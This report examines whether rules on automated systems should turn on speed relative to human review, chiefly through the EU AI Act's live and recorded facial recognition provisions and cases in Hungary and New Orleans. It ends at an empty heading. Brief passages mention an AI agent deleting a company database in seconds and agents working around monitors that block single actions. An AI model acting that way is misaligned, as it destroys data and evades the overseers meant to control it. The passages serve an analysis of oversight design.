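# Should AI rules depend on how fast a system acts relative to human review?

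## What it means for a rule to depend on speed

Most rules about automated systems depend on what the system is for, such as lending, driving, diagnosis or policing, but some depend on how fast it acts. The European Union's AI Act limits police use of live facial recognition, which matches faces against a list as people pass a camera, more tightly than searches of stored images. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far too quickly. The idea behind such rules is that an automated system poses a different kind of risk once it acts faster than a person can check it.

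A rule based on speed fits some cases well. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions through software tools with little or no human direction between them) deleted a company's database in nine seconds, which left very little time for anyone to object. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a different kind of case, a bottle factory whose machinery runs on a program for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with bottles he cannot sell because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory ran slowly enough that a person could have switched it off at any point in those months. A rule for fast machines would cover the deletion but not the factory, which raises the question of whether a rule should measure speed itself or something else that speed often accompanies.

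### Terms

*Latency* is the time between a system receiving its input and its action taking effect. When people must approve some of the actions, human review usually accounts for most of the latency. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a study of AI agents in finance, models the average latency as L + (1 − p)W, where L is the automatic processing time, p is the share of cases that skip human review, and W is the time that review adds. If L is one minute, W is a day, and one case in ten goes to a person, the average is 145 minutes. Human review accounts for 144 of those minutes, so doubling the speed of the software would save only thirty seconds.

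The *review window* is the time from when a person could first learn of an action until nobody can prevent or undo its harm. It can be long even when latency is short. A bank transfer that goes through in one second has a review window of two days if the bank can recall it for that long. An agent that works on a problem for six hours has long latency, but its review window is zero if it then sends money that nobody can get back, without first showing anyone its plan. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people have to recognise a dangerous process and act "while effective intervention remains possible".

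*Detection time* is how long it takes someone to notice that something has gone wrong. The review window starts when a person *could* know, even if nobody has noticed yet. For example, the owner of the bottle factory could have counted his stock in the first week.

*Reversibility* means whether someone can undo an action, how fully, and with how much effort or expense. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives four examples of irreversible actions: sending emails to third parties, executing financial transactions, modifying live databases and deploying code to live systems. The list is a bit rough, because a company with a good backup can restore a database and engineers often withdraw faulty code, while an email can't be taken back once a third party has read it. Reversibility is separate from urgency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, lists both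 among five criteria for how much autonomy to allow, along with the size of the consequences, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers.

*Review load* is the number of decisions awaiting review multiplied by the time each needs, compared with the reviewers' available time.

A system is *reviewable* if someone with the authority to do so can reconstruct, judge and correct its actions. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, developed the concept from English administrative law, under which courts examine the decisions of public authorities. Judges in these cases mostly examine how the decision was made, not whether it was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, handed the decision over entirely to someone else, or appeared biased. A judge can answer these questions without knowing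 what the official was thinking. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can do much the same for an automated decision without understanding how the model works, provided that the organisation keeps suitable records of how it commissioned, built and used the system, and of any later investigation.

They want organisations to keep records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will rely on them, rather than record everything, because a huge, disorganised log can hide a problem just as a missing one can. Records alone do not correct anything, so authority also belongs in the definition. The definition does not mention time. A very fast system can be reviewable if it keeps good records and its actions are easy to undo. If its actions are irreversible, the same records will still help to prevent a second accident, but they cannot undo the harm from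 the first.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In a lecture in December 1959, Norbert Wiener warned that machines could act too fast for the people supervising them to keep up. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The journal *Science* printed the lecture in May 1960.

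His argument starts from the premise that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. A person may therefore not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, so criticism that is possible in theory may be useless in practice. He compared this to driving, where the car may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

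Wiener also saw that an off switch does not solve the problem, because someone has to know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but the brain receives no signal of their position, so the patient cannot stand up. Similarly, when a machine handles incoming data faster than its operators can follow, they have the means to stop it but lack the information to know when. He concluded that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

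Wiener's argument supports speed rules less directly than it first appears to. First, he wrote about action that is both fast and irrevocable, so speed is only one of two conditions. Second, he pointed out that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example of the opposite case was the individual scientist, whose working life is short compared with the development of science and who sees only a small part of where it is going.

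Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel worked at IBM and had written a program that learned to play checkers well enough to beat him. Wiener had used learning programs of this kind as evidence that machines could escape their makers' control. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argues, are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down.

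This argument is about where a machine's purposes come from, and accepting it does not resolve the concern about timing. The bottle factory does exactly what somebody told it to do, and so does a program that carries out a mistyped instruction ten thousand times in one morning. Samuel's own account of his checkers program supports Wiener's premise. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports that Samuel attributed the program's victories to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

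Burck also reported a more specific warning, made by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler in *Science*, that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them. Burck thought the warnings one-sided because they came from supposition rather than experience, but he granted that they had a point and added that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed. In comments from around 1981, Samuel still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done (Samuel, 1981, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*). That may be a fair judgment of two decades of computing, but it doesn't settle what to do about a particular machine that finishes before its operator can react.

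### Three ways in which review fails

"Too fast for human review" can describe at least three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Some actions are over before anyone can react, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. A later reviewer can assign blame and perhaps arrange compensation, but cannot prevent the action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that review after the fact is not enough by itself where irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that kill switches, which stop a system's activity at once, and rollbacks, which return it to an earlier state, may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible.

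In others there are too many actions to check, even if none of them is quick. A team that can properly examine fifty cases a day has the same trouble with five hundred slow decisions as with five hundred fast ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and describes its effects on reviewers. They come to trust the system's output and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they would need to object. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that the quality of review can drop when requests become too frequent or too hurried, so asking for more approvals can make these problems worse.

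In other cases, nobody notices the problem. At the bottle factory, the volume was manageable and there was plenty of time, but no one was looking at the right number. Overload can also keep people from noticing, since oversight can become saturated long before a visible failure gets through.

Slowing a system down helps directly when it acts before reviewers can respond. It helps with reviewer overload only if it also reduces the number of cases. It does almost nothing about errors that nobody notices, and may even make them harder to notice, because a sudden burst of mistakes tends to attract more attention than the same mistakes spread over time.

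### Two rough formulas

The two formulas below make the comparison easier. The first is an informal one made for this report to compare cases. The second is a standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, applied here to human reviewers. The numbers used with both are invented.

Harm before a stop = rate of action × (detection time + decision time + stopping time) × harm per action

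Suppose a payment system malfunctions and sends 100 bad payments a second, each costing $10. An alarm sounds after two seconds, the operator takes five to decide, and the shutdown takes three. In those ten seconds, the system makes 1,000 bad payments and loses $10,000.

Suppose a billing system overcharges ten customers an hour by the same $10, and nobody notices until an audit 98 days later. Managers then need a day to decide what to do, and technicians need another day to switch the system off. Over those 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the system makes 24,000 overcharges and causes $240,000 of harm. It acts 36,000 times more slowly than the payment system but causes 24 times as much harm.

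Speed still matters because a higher rate increases the loss from each second of human delay. The payment system loses $1,000 every second, so if its operator had needed four minutes instead of ten seconds, its losses would have matched the billing system's.

The formula does not include latency, which is easy to confuse with rate. An airbag inflates in a fraction of a second but may do so only once in the life of a car. A tax office's computer might take all night to prepare 50,000 letters and then send them all at once. Latency matters most when the question is whether anyone can catch a particular action before it takes effect.

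Stopping time needs a careful definition, because blocking an action does not necessarily stop the system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that automated monitors that can block an AI agent generally block only individual actions, and the agent can keep looking for workarounds at machine speed.

The formula fails when harm is not proportional to the number of actions. Sales on a falling market can push the price down and set off further sales, so that the thousandth sale does far more damage than the first. When a secret leaks, the first copy does most of the harm. The formula also overstates the damage when the organisation can reverse the harm afterwards, as the billing company could by refunding its customers. It is no use for a single irreversible act. If one command destroys the only copy of a company's records, there is no rate to measure, and stopping the system quickly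 saves nothing because the first action caused the entire loss.

The second formula is for overload:

Review load = arrivals per hour × hours per review ÷ number of reviewers

The load on reviewers must stay below 1, or the queue grows without end. Suppose 60 decisions arrive each hour, a proper review takes six minutes (0.1 hours), and there are eight reviewers. The load is 60 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.75. If arrivals rise to 100 an hour, the load rises to 1.25. The reviewers can handle only 80 an hour, so 160 decisions are waiting by the end of an eight-hour day.

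A manager could cut the load to about 0.2 without hiring anyone, by telling staff to spend one minute on each case. The eight reviewers would then look underworked. So the formula is meaningful only if "hours per review" is the time a real review needs, not the time reviewers spend.

Averages can also mislead. If 400 warnings reach the same eight people at once, the last one waits about five hours, even if the rest of the week has been quiet. That wait counts as decision time in the first formula, and the agents keep working during it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that AI companies report how long their staff take to review and deal with a problem after an automated monitor has correctly flagged it, partly because a surge of warnings could delay the response until it is too late.

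### How laws use speed

Legislators and regulators have used speed in at least five ways:

- They ban or restrict the faster use of a technology and leave the slower one more freely available, as with live and recorded facial recognition.
- They add duties above a speed threshold. A firm that trades fast enough may, for instance, have to meet requirements that slower traders escape.
- They require a minimum time for the human, such as a warning period before an automated car hands control back to its driver.
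- They force a pause. A trading halt, or circuit breaker, is an automatic pause in trading set off by a large price move.
- They relax review because there is no time for it. Air defence is the clearest case, since an incoming missile may arrive before an officer can approve the shot.

The first and last items both start from the fact that a person cannot check the action in time, but one leads to a restriction and the other to a permission. The choice between them depends on how much harm waiting would do, not on speed. The lack of time for review is a reason to forbid the action or slow it down if waiting does little harm and a mistake is hard to repair. But if people would die because the machine waited, it is a reason to let the machine proceed within limits that someone has set in advance.

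Speed is still a good practical criterion for a rule because an inspector can measure it. Timestamps show latency fairly definitely, while lawyers can argue for a long time over whether a harm was reversible or a review was meaningful. But a measurable threshold also gives companies a reason to comply with the number alone. A company could make its system count as slow by adding a one-hour delay to every automated decision, without assigning anyone to review the decisions during that hour.

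## Live and recorded facial recognition in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, police who use live facial recognition in public places are usually breaking the law. Police who run the same software over recorded footage usually are not. The definitions are in Article 3 and the ban on live use is in Article 5. The European Commission publishes the Act online provision by provision, and four other provisions matter here. Article 14 covers human oversight and Article 26 covers the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. Recital 17 explains the difference between live and recorded use, and Recital 35 explains why live use needs authorisation. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They help courts to interpret the articles but create no duties themselves.)

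### What counts as live

The Act's term for this technology is "remote biometric identification". Article 3(41) defines it as the use of AI to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The definition covers voices and ways of walking as well as faces. It excludes verification, such as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph.

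The Act then divides these systems by latency. Under Recital 17, a "real-time" system captures, compares and identifies "instantaneously, near-instantaneously or in any event without a significant delay". A "post" system works on existing pictures or video and makes the comparison only after a significant delay. To stop anyone from adding a pause so that a live system counts as a recorded one, Article 3(42) treats a system with a limited short delay as real-time, and the recital rules out evasion "by providing for minor delays".

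Neither provision gives a number of seconds or minutes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, leave the question to case-by-case judgment, but generally treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. Police who screen visitors as they enter a concert are using the technology live, while a search of the footage after the concert to identify someone who caused an incident counts as recorded use. If an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and submits the picture for an immediate search, that may also count as live use, depending on the circumstances.

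The Commission explains that the line between live and recorded recognition has to be based on time because the same devices increasingly do both. But its test depends on where the person is, which is closer to the practical question of whether police can still act on a match on the spot. The test is unclear in two ways. The words "at least" mean that a delay might sometimes be significant even while the person is still present. And the "place" could be a turnstile or a whole stadium, which changes when a delay becomes significant by several hours.

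### The ban on live police use

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) has applied since 2 February 2025. Speed is only one of its conditions, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that all of them must be met. The ban covers the use of a remote identification system in real time, in a publicly accessible space, for law enforcement. A shopping centre that looks for shoplifters on its own behalf falls outside the ban, although data protection law may still prohibit this. If the police entrust the search to the shopping centre, the ban applies. Companies may still sell live systems, because the ban covers only their use.

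The Act allows three exceptions, each of which must be strictly necessary:

- Searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
- Locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II of the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. The list includes murder, rape, armed robbery, sabotage and environmental crime.

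A country must pass its own law before its police can use live facial recognition under the Act's exceptions. Criminal law also differs across the EU. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas give the example of rape in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), which EU countries define differently, so a live search might be lawful in one country and illegal in its neighbour.

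Police also need authorisation each time they use the system to identify people, from a judge or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They do not need it to install cameras capable of facial recognition. The judge or authority must find the use necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, its area and the people it targets.

Police may start without authorisation if urgency makes it "effectively and objectively impossible" to get it beforehand. They must then apply for it without undue delay and within 24 hours. The European Commission counts the 24 hours from when police switch the system on and it makes its first comparison. If the authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results, including any watchlist they built specially for the search. Deleting these can't undo an arrest that officers made in the meantime.

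Outside these urgent cases, the judge decides in advance who the police may look for, where and for how long, and the software can then run at full speed within those limits. The judge therefore does not have to keep up with the software. This approval covers the search as a whole, though, and someone still has to decide whether each match is right.

Under Article 5(3), police also may not rely solely on a live match to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on an identification from live or recorded footage until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check where it would be disproportionate. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator, according to an extract from the Act published by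 the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

### The rules for recorded use

The Act allows police to use facial recognition on recordings, but classes this use as high-risk and sets extra conditions in Article 26(10). When police search recordings for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. Unlike Article 5, which covers live use, Article 26(10) does not require the administrative authority to be independent.

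Police may make the request beforehand, or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". The article does not specify when the 48 hours begin. Giannini and Tas count them from the use of the system, and point out that police can apply afterwards without having to show urgency.

If the AI Act separates live from recorded facial recognition to protect the chance of review, its rules on authorisation are strange. Police can usually wait for a judge before searching a recording, but not when they are looking for a kidnapper on the move. Yet police who search a recording get twice as long to apply for authorisation as police who search a live crowd, and do not have to explain why they could not apply earlier. The lighter rule makes sense only if recorded searches do less harm, which is disputed.

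Police need no authorisation under this article for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided that they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. For example, if a camera films a stranger breaking into a shop, police can compare the stranger's face with their custody photographs to find a name. If they then want to search other cameras' footage to find out where that person went, they need authorisation. The exemption is wide in practice because identifying an unknown person is one of the most obvious reasons to search a recording.

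Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the software's output alone. They must document each use in the police file and report annually on their use of these systems. If the authority refuses to authorise a search, police must stop it and delete the personal data linked to it.

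### When the duties for recorded use begin

These duties for recorded use do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

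Many police forces will have even longer to comply. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 if a system is on the market or in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly. Recital 39 of the amending law applies this grace period to a model rather than to each unit, so a police force that buys another copy of an old system in 2029 appears to get the extra time too.

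As of December 2026, the ban on live use has been in force for 22 months and the duties for recorded use are at least a year away. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil and human rights organisations, argued in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that police could not lawfully search recordings until national laws met the Act's conditions. The European Commission, by contrast, describes recorded use as not prohibited. Police must still follow existing data protection law, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

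The requirement that two people verify each match has the same new start date, including for live use. A country that allows live searches today must provide for authorisation by a judge or independent authority, but the AI Act does not yet require the two-person check.

### The reasons for stricter rules on live use

The European Commission explains the ban by drawing on Recital 32 of the Act. The recital cites the immediate impact of live identification and the limited opportunities to check or correct it. It also cites the number of people whose private lives are affected, the feeling of constant surveillance, and the risk that people will stay away from public assemblies. Some of these reasons distinguish live from recorded use better than others.

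A live match can affect someone within minutes. In *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, Asress Adimi Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University in London, lists missed flights, wrongful arrests and long police interrogations among the possible results. A recorded match can also lead to a wrongful arrest, but usually later. That difference matters, but delay does not guarantee a better outcome. Gikay mentions a man in New Jersey who spent eleven days in jail after facial recognition software misidentified him. He presents the case as a warning, particularly about live systems, but eleven days was plenty of time to discover the mistake. The man needed someone to check the match properly, which a slower system would not have provided.

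The argument about correction is stronger, because live use leaves much less time to review a match before police act. If a person will leave the station in two minutes, two people have to verify the match before then. With a week-old recording, the same two people can compare more images and, as the Commission suggests, check whether the suspect was somewhere else at the time. Live use also puts pressure on the reviewers, because waiting may mean losing a dangerous suspect.

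After police have acted, however, a mistaken match from recorded footage can be harder to correct than a live one. Someone whom officers stop by mistake after a live match may be able to clear it up on the spot by showing identification. Someone who first hears about a mistaken match three months later would have a long time to challenge it, but he may no longer remember where he was that day, and the shop whose camera filmed him there may have erased the footage.

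The argument about public assembly applies at least as well to searches of recorded footage. As Giannini and Tas note, people may fear identification even months after a public event. A protester with that fear has little reason to care whether the software runs during the march or the following month.

The Commission's guidelines give the example of police who want to identify the organiser of a street protest who failed to notify the authorities, an offence with a maximum sentence of six months. The police compare footage from street and metro cameras with photographs on social media. The AI Act does not prohibit this search, but it would prohibit a live search for the same person because the offence is too minor for any of the exceptions. The police might not need authorisation under Article 26(10), since they are trying to identify an unknown organiser.

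The Commission based this example on *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. The court held that using facial recognition against a protester, both live and on recordings, was disproportionate because he had posed no danger to public order or transport safety. The Commission therefore doubts that the search in its example would be strictly necessary, as data protection law requires. So the protester may well be protected, but by human rights and data protection law rather than by the AI Act's distinction between live and recorded use.

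Live systems have to scan everyone present, even when police are looking for one person, as EDRi points out in a guide summarised in Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*. A search through recorded video of a crowd also scans everyone in it. But a search that compares one picture, such as a still of a burglar, with a database of custody photographs need not include the other people who walked past the camera. Whether bystanders are scanned therefore depends on how police choose the faces to search, not on the age of the picture.

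Live identification also allows police to follow someone through a city and intercept them, as the Commission notes. Recordings can show only where a person has been. Tracking people in real time is probably the most distinctive power of live use, and it is also the reason for the exceptions, since police looking for a kidnapped child need to know where the child is now.

### The critics' argument and the reply

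The critics want stricter rules for recorded searches without relaxing those for live searches. While the EU institutions were negotiating the Act, the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, called the distinction between the two "arbitrary". Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* reports the organisation's argument that police could stockpile pictures of faces from untargeted scanning and identify the people later, which would undermine human rights just as much as live scanning.

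CDT Europe wanted the law to focus on targeting instead. A search is targeted if an officer selects one person and searches for that face, even if the result comes back almost at once, and untargeted if a system scans a whole crowd. The final Act partly reflects this concern, since Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches of recorded footage. But the article mainly requires a link to a crime or a missing person. Police who search a month of footage from an entire metro network for one suspect have that link, even though the software may process millions of other faces.

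EDRi went further and argued that recorded identification can do more harm than live identification. Giannini and Tas say this might be because police can draw on a larger collection of data and have more time to process it. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also criticised the distinction in their 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act, arguing that whether identification happens in real time does not always determine how intrusive it is.

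Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches one face in every 10,000. A live camera that sees 20,000 faces a day would produce two false alerts a day. A search through 30 days of recordings from 200 such cameras would cover 120 million faces and produce 12,000 false matches. If two people each spent five minutes on every match, checking them all would take 2,000 hours. Police would presumably look only at the closest matches, which would reduce the work but might miss the person they want. A live network of 200 cameras would produce as many false alerts over the month, but police would have to run it the whole time with the right names already on the list, whereas with recordings they can choose the names afterwards.

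This ability to choose later is the main reason to think that recorded searches can reveal more than live ones. A live system with a short watchlist can discard the data of everyone who does not match, while an archive keeps footage of everyone, so police can later look up who met whom, who visited a clinic, or who attended a series of meetings over a year. The rules on necessity and authorisation limit which searches police may lawfully run, but the information remains available for as long as they keep the footage.

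Gikay defends the Act's approach, mainly against campaigners who want to ban live use completely. He argues that live use can cause greater harm than recorded use, which justifies special restrictions, but that a total ban would give up benefits in exceptional cases. The Act confines live use to a few legitimate purposes, makes police justify it, and requires an independent decision beforehand. He adds that limited live use would not greatly increase surveillance, because companies already collect huge amounts of personal data and police in many places can get camera footage without a warrant.

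Gikay's first argument counters the claim that live and recorded use are the same, at least for mistaken stops and arrests. His last argument supports the critics, because if police already have easy access to footage, facial recognition makes that footage far more revealing, and strict rules on live use do not address this. Gikay gives a good reason to regulate live use carefully but does not show that recorded use needs less protection.

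The distinction between live and recorded use therefore seems well suited to addressing hurried mistakes that lead officers to stop the wrong person. It is poorly suited to addressing the loss of anonymity, which depends more on how many people police scan, how long they keep the footage and what they may search it for.

### The same camera with three delays

Suppose police put a camera in the ticket hall of a railway station, with a watchlist of five known suspects in a series of burglaries. Most passengers cross the hall in about three minutes. The country has passed a law that allows every exception in the AI Act. The table shows the legal position once the duties for recorded use apply in full.

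| Delay before the match | Status under the Act | What police need | What police can do with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | Live | No authorisation is available, because burglary is not in Annex II | Stop the person in the ticket hall |
| Ten minutes | Probably recorded | Authorisation, requested within 48 hours at the latest | Send officers to meet the person's train |
| One week | Recorded | Authorisation, requested within 48 hours at the latest | Investigate, then visit the person at home |

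Both searches use the same software, camera and watchlist, so the chance of a false match is the same. But the law treats a search after two seconds very differently from one after a week. A judge could not approve the live search, however carefully the police planned it, whereas the police could search the week-old footage first and apply for approval the next day. They would still need that approval, because the exemption for an initial identification does not apply when they already know who the suspects are.

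If the five people were suspects in armed robberies instead, a judge could authorise the live search, but police would still need a reason to expect them at that station. The European Commission describes a police van scanning football fans against a general list of wanted people. It considers this illegal because the list is not specific enough and has no connection with the match.

A ten-minute delay is the difficult case. Under the Commission's test, the delay is significant because the passengers have probably left the hall. *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, interprets the test the same way: once the person has probably left, the search falls outside the ban but remains high-risk. In a stadium, where spectators stay in their seats for two hours, a search after the same delay would probably count as live.

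Police might also have added the ten minutes on purpose. A built-in delay of four minutes would pass the Commission's test, because the ticket hall would be empty by then, but it looks very much like the evasion that Recital 17 is meant to prevent. The Commission calls its guidelines a first interpretation of the Act, and a court could decide that such a delay is minor even though the passengers have gone.

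The risk barely changes over those ten minutes. If a passenger has left the ticket hall and boarded a train, officers can wait at the next station. They have more time to verify the match than they would in the hall, but they can still stop the wrong person that afternoon. The passenger would lose the protection of the live ban and gain only a few minutes in which officers might check the match.

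If police run facial recognition on station footage a week after it was recorded, they have time to check where the suspect was that day before going to their home. But they must have kept a week of footage of everyone who used the station, and they can search it again next month for somebody else.

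## Police facial recognition that blurs live and recorded use

Police in several countries use facial recognition in ways that are hard to classify as live or recorded. Hungarian police may take a still from a recording and search for a face in it, perhaps while the person is still marching. In New Orleans, a private organisation ran live cameras and sent the results to officers' phones.

### Hungary

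In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, banned public assemblies that depict or promote homosexuality or gender change, including the annual Budapest Pride march. Anyone who took part in a banned assembly risked a fine of up to €500, according to the *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) by three rights organisations, Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee. The same legislation let police use facial recognition for every petty offence, when previously they could use it only for crimes and for petty offences punishable by imprisonment.

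The government justified the ban as child protection. The reasons printed in Magyar Közlöny, the official gazette, add that protecting children requires penalties for people who stay at a banned assembly after police there have expressly told them about the ban. A facial recognition match could therefore prove only part of the offence, since it might show that someone was at the assembly but not that they had heard the announcement.

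Hungarian law provides for two kinds of search, according to EDRi's legal analysis of the 2025 changes. In the standard procedure, police send a picture to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which compares it with a register built from identity card, passport and driving licence photographs. The institute reports a match only if two of its experts independently agree on it. For petty offences, police instead connect directly to the institute's system. The software returns the five closest matches, and the police decide which may be the suspect.

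The quicker procedure leaves out the independent check, and most faces on a list of five will usually belong to the wrong people. The register also covers much of the population, so a marcher with no police record could easily appear on someone else's list.

The system's speed remains unclear. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked for its processing speed and accuracy, the authorities refused to provide them, and police said they collected no statistics on wrongful identifications. The organisation also asked how police would cope if the software identified thousands of demonstrators at once. The replies cited only a rule that related cases "may be merged". If police searched for 50,000 marchers and an officer spent three minutes on each list of five possible matches, checking them all would take 2,500 hours, however fast the software was.

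EDRi argues that these searches count as live use under the EU's AI Act. Police can open a petty offence case during a march, take a still from their own video and send it over the direct connection, and the Hungarian law doesn't make them wait until the march is over. Under the European Commission's test, such a search could count as live for as long as the person is at the march, which may be hours. Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues conclude in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* that police could identify protesters "within moments".

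A second dispute is whether the ban, which covers searches for "criminal offences", applies to petty offences at all. EDRi argues that it does, because EU courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its name in national law. It adds that Hungary's data protection law counts the pursuit of petty offences as law enforcement. If the ban did not cover petty offences, people suspected of them would have less protection than people suspected of serious ones.

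The critics have a good case about what the law allowed, but they had less evidence of what police did. EDRi acknowledged that it had inferred the direct connection at demonstrations from the legislation and was still seeking confirmation. The AI Act bans the *use* of live recognition, so a law that leaves room for fast searches does not by itself show a breach. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality would depend on whether police ran the software in real time or after the event. An officer who searched for a marcher's face during the march might therefore break the ban, while one who searched the same picture the next morning probably would not, even though the marcher would face the same fine.

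The authorities could collect an unpaid fine as a tax after 30 days even if the person had appealed, so a marcher might have to pay first and seek a refund later.

Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 as a municipal event. An estimated quarter of a million people took part and police did not intervene, as Robson (2026) reports in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*. The authorities announced that they would not bring petty offence cases against participants, so there was no fine through which to test whether a search had been live. However, prosecutors charged the mayor of Budapest and the organiser of a smaller march in the city of Pécs in early 2026, although Robson reports that the authorities later dropped the proceedings over the Budapest march.

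Orbán lost power in April 2026. That month the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the child protection provision behind the assembly ban was contrary to EU law. In June, police could still use facial recognition for any petty offence, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), which proposed that parliament restore the earlier limits. That year's Pride took place without restrictions. On 13 October the new parliament removed the specific ban on LGBTQ+ content from the child protection rules, as Boland (2026) reports in *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years*. But the facial recognition rules are in a separate law, so that change does not by itself stop police from using the technology for petty offences such as jaywalking.

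### New Orleans

For about two years, police in New Orleans received live facial recognition matches from cameras owned by Project NOLA, a nonprofit. Project NOLA chooses where to put the cameras, maintains the database of suspects and monitors the footage from a university campus, according to the magazine Bolts. When the software found a possible match, it sent an alert to officers' phones through an app, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). An officer close enough could act on it immediately.

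A 2022 city ordinance allowed facial recognition only for searches in specific violent crime cases (Agaro, 2025, *Project Dystopia*). Police also had to wait until after an incident and get a supervisor's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions*. Project NOLA instead started with a list of faces and waited for those people to walk past, which left no natural moment for a supervisor to approve a search.

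The list contained roughly 250 people. Some were wanted by police, and others were people the nonprofit itself believed to be involved in violent crime, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?*. No judge had to approve the names. Even perfectly accurate software could have sent police after someone they had no good reason to stop.

In April 2025, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the arrangement, police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts because she had concluded that they probably broke the ordinance. The live scanning continued, and Project NOLA's staff still received alerts and passed suspects' locations to police by phone call and text message, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Staff could now catch an obvious mismatch before contacting an officer, but they worked for the organisation that kept the list, and a phone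 call adds so little delay that the search would almost certainly still count as live under the EU's test.

Kirkpatrick wanted the direct alerts back. She cited the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail that May, two of whom police caught with the help of facial recognition. Project NOLA's director, Bryan Lagarde, said officers missed one escapee by minutes. This is good evidence that speed can help in a manhunt, but much weaker evidence for a permanent private watchlist, because the authorities knew which ten men they were looking for and a judge could have approved a search for them within hours.

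The New Orleans city council considered an ordinance that would have let the police or an outside operator scan public spaces live and send automated alerts. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program* reported that the proposal barred use of the data for immigration enforcement, but that critics considered its safeguards weak. The sponsor withdrew the ordinance in August 2025, and his mayoral campaign said it needed "further study on impacts", according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

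### The United Kingdom

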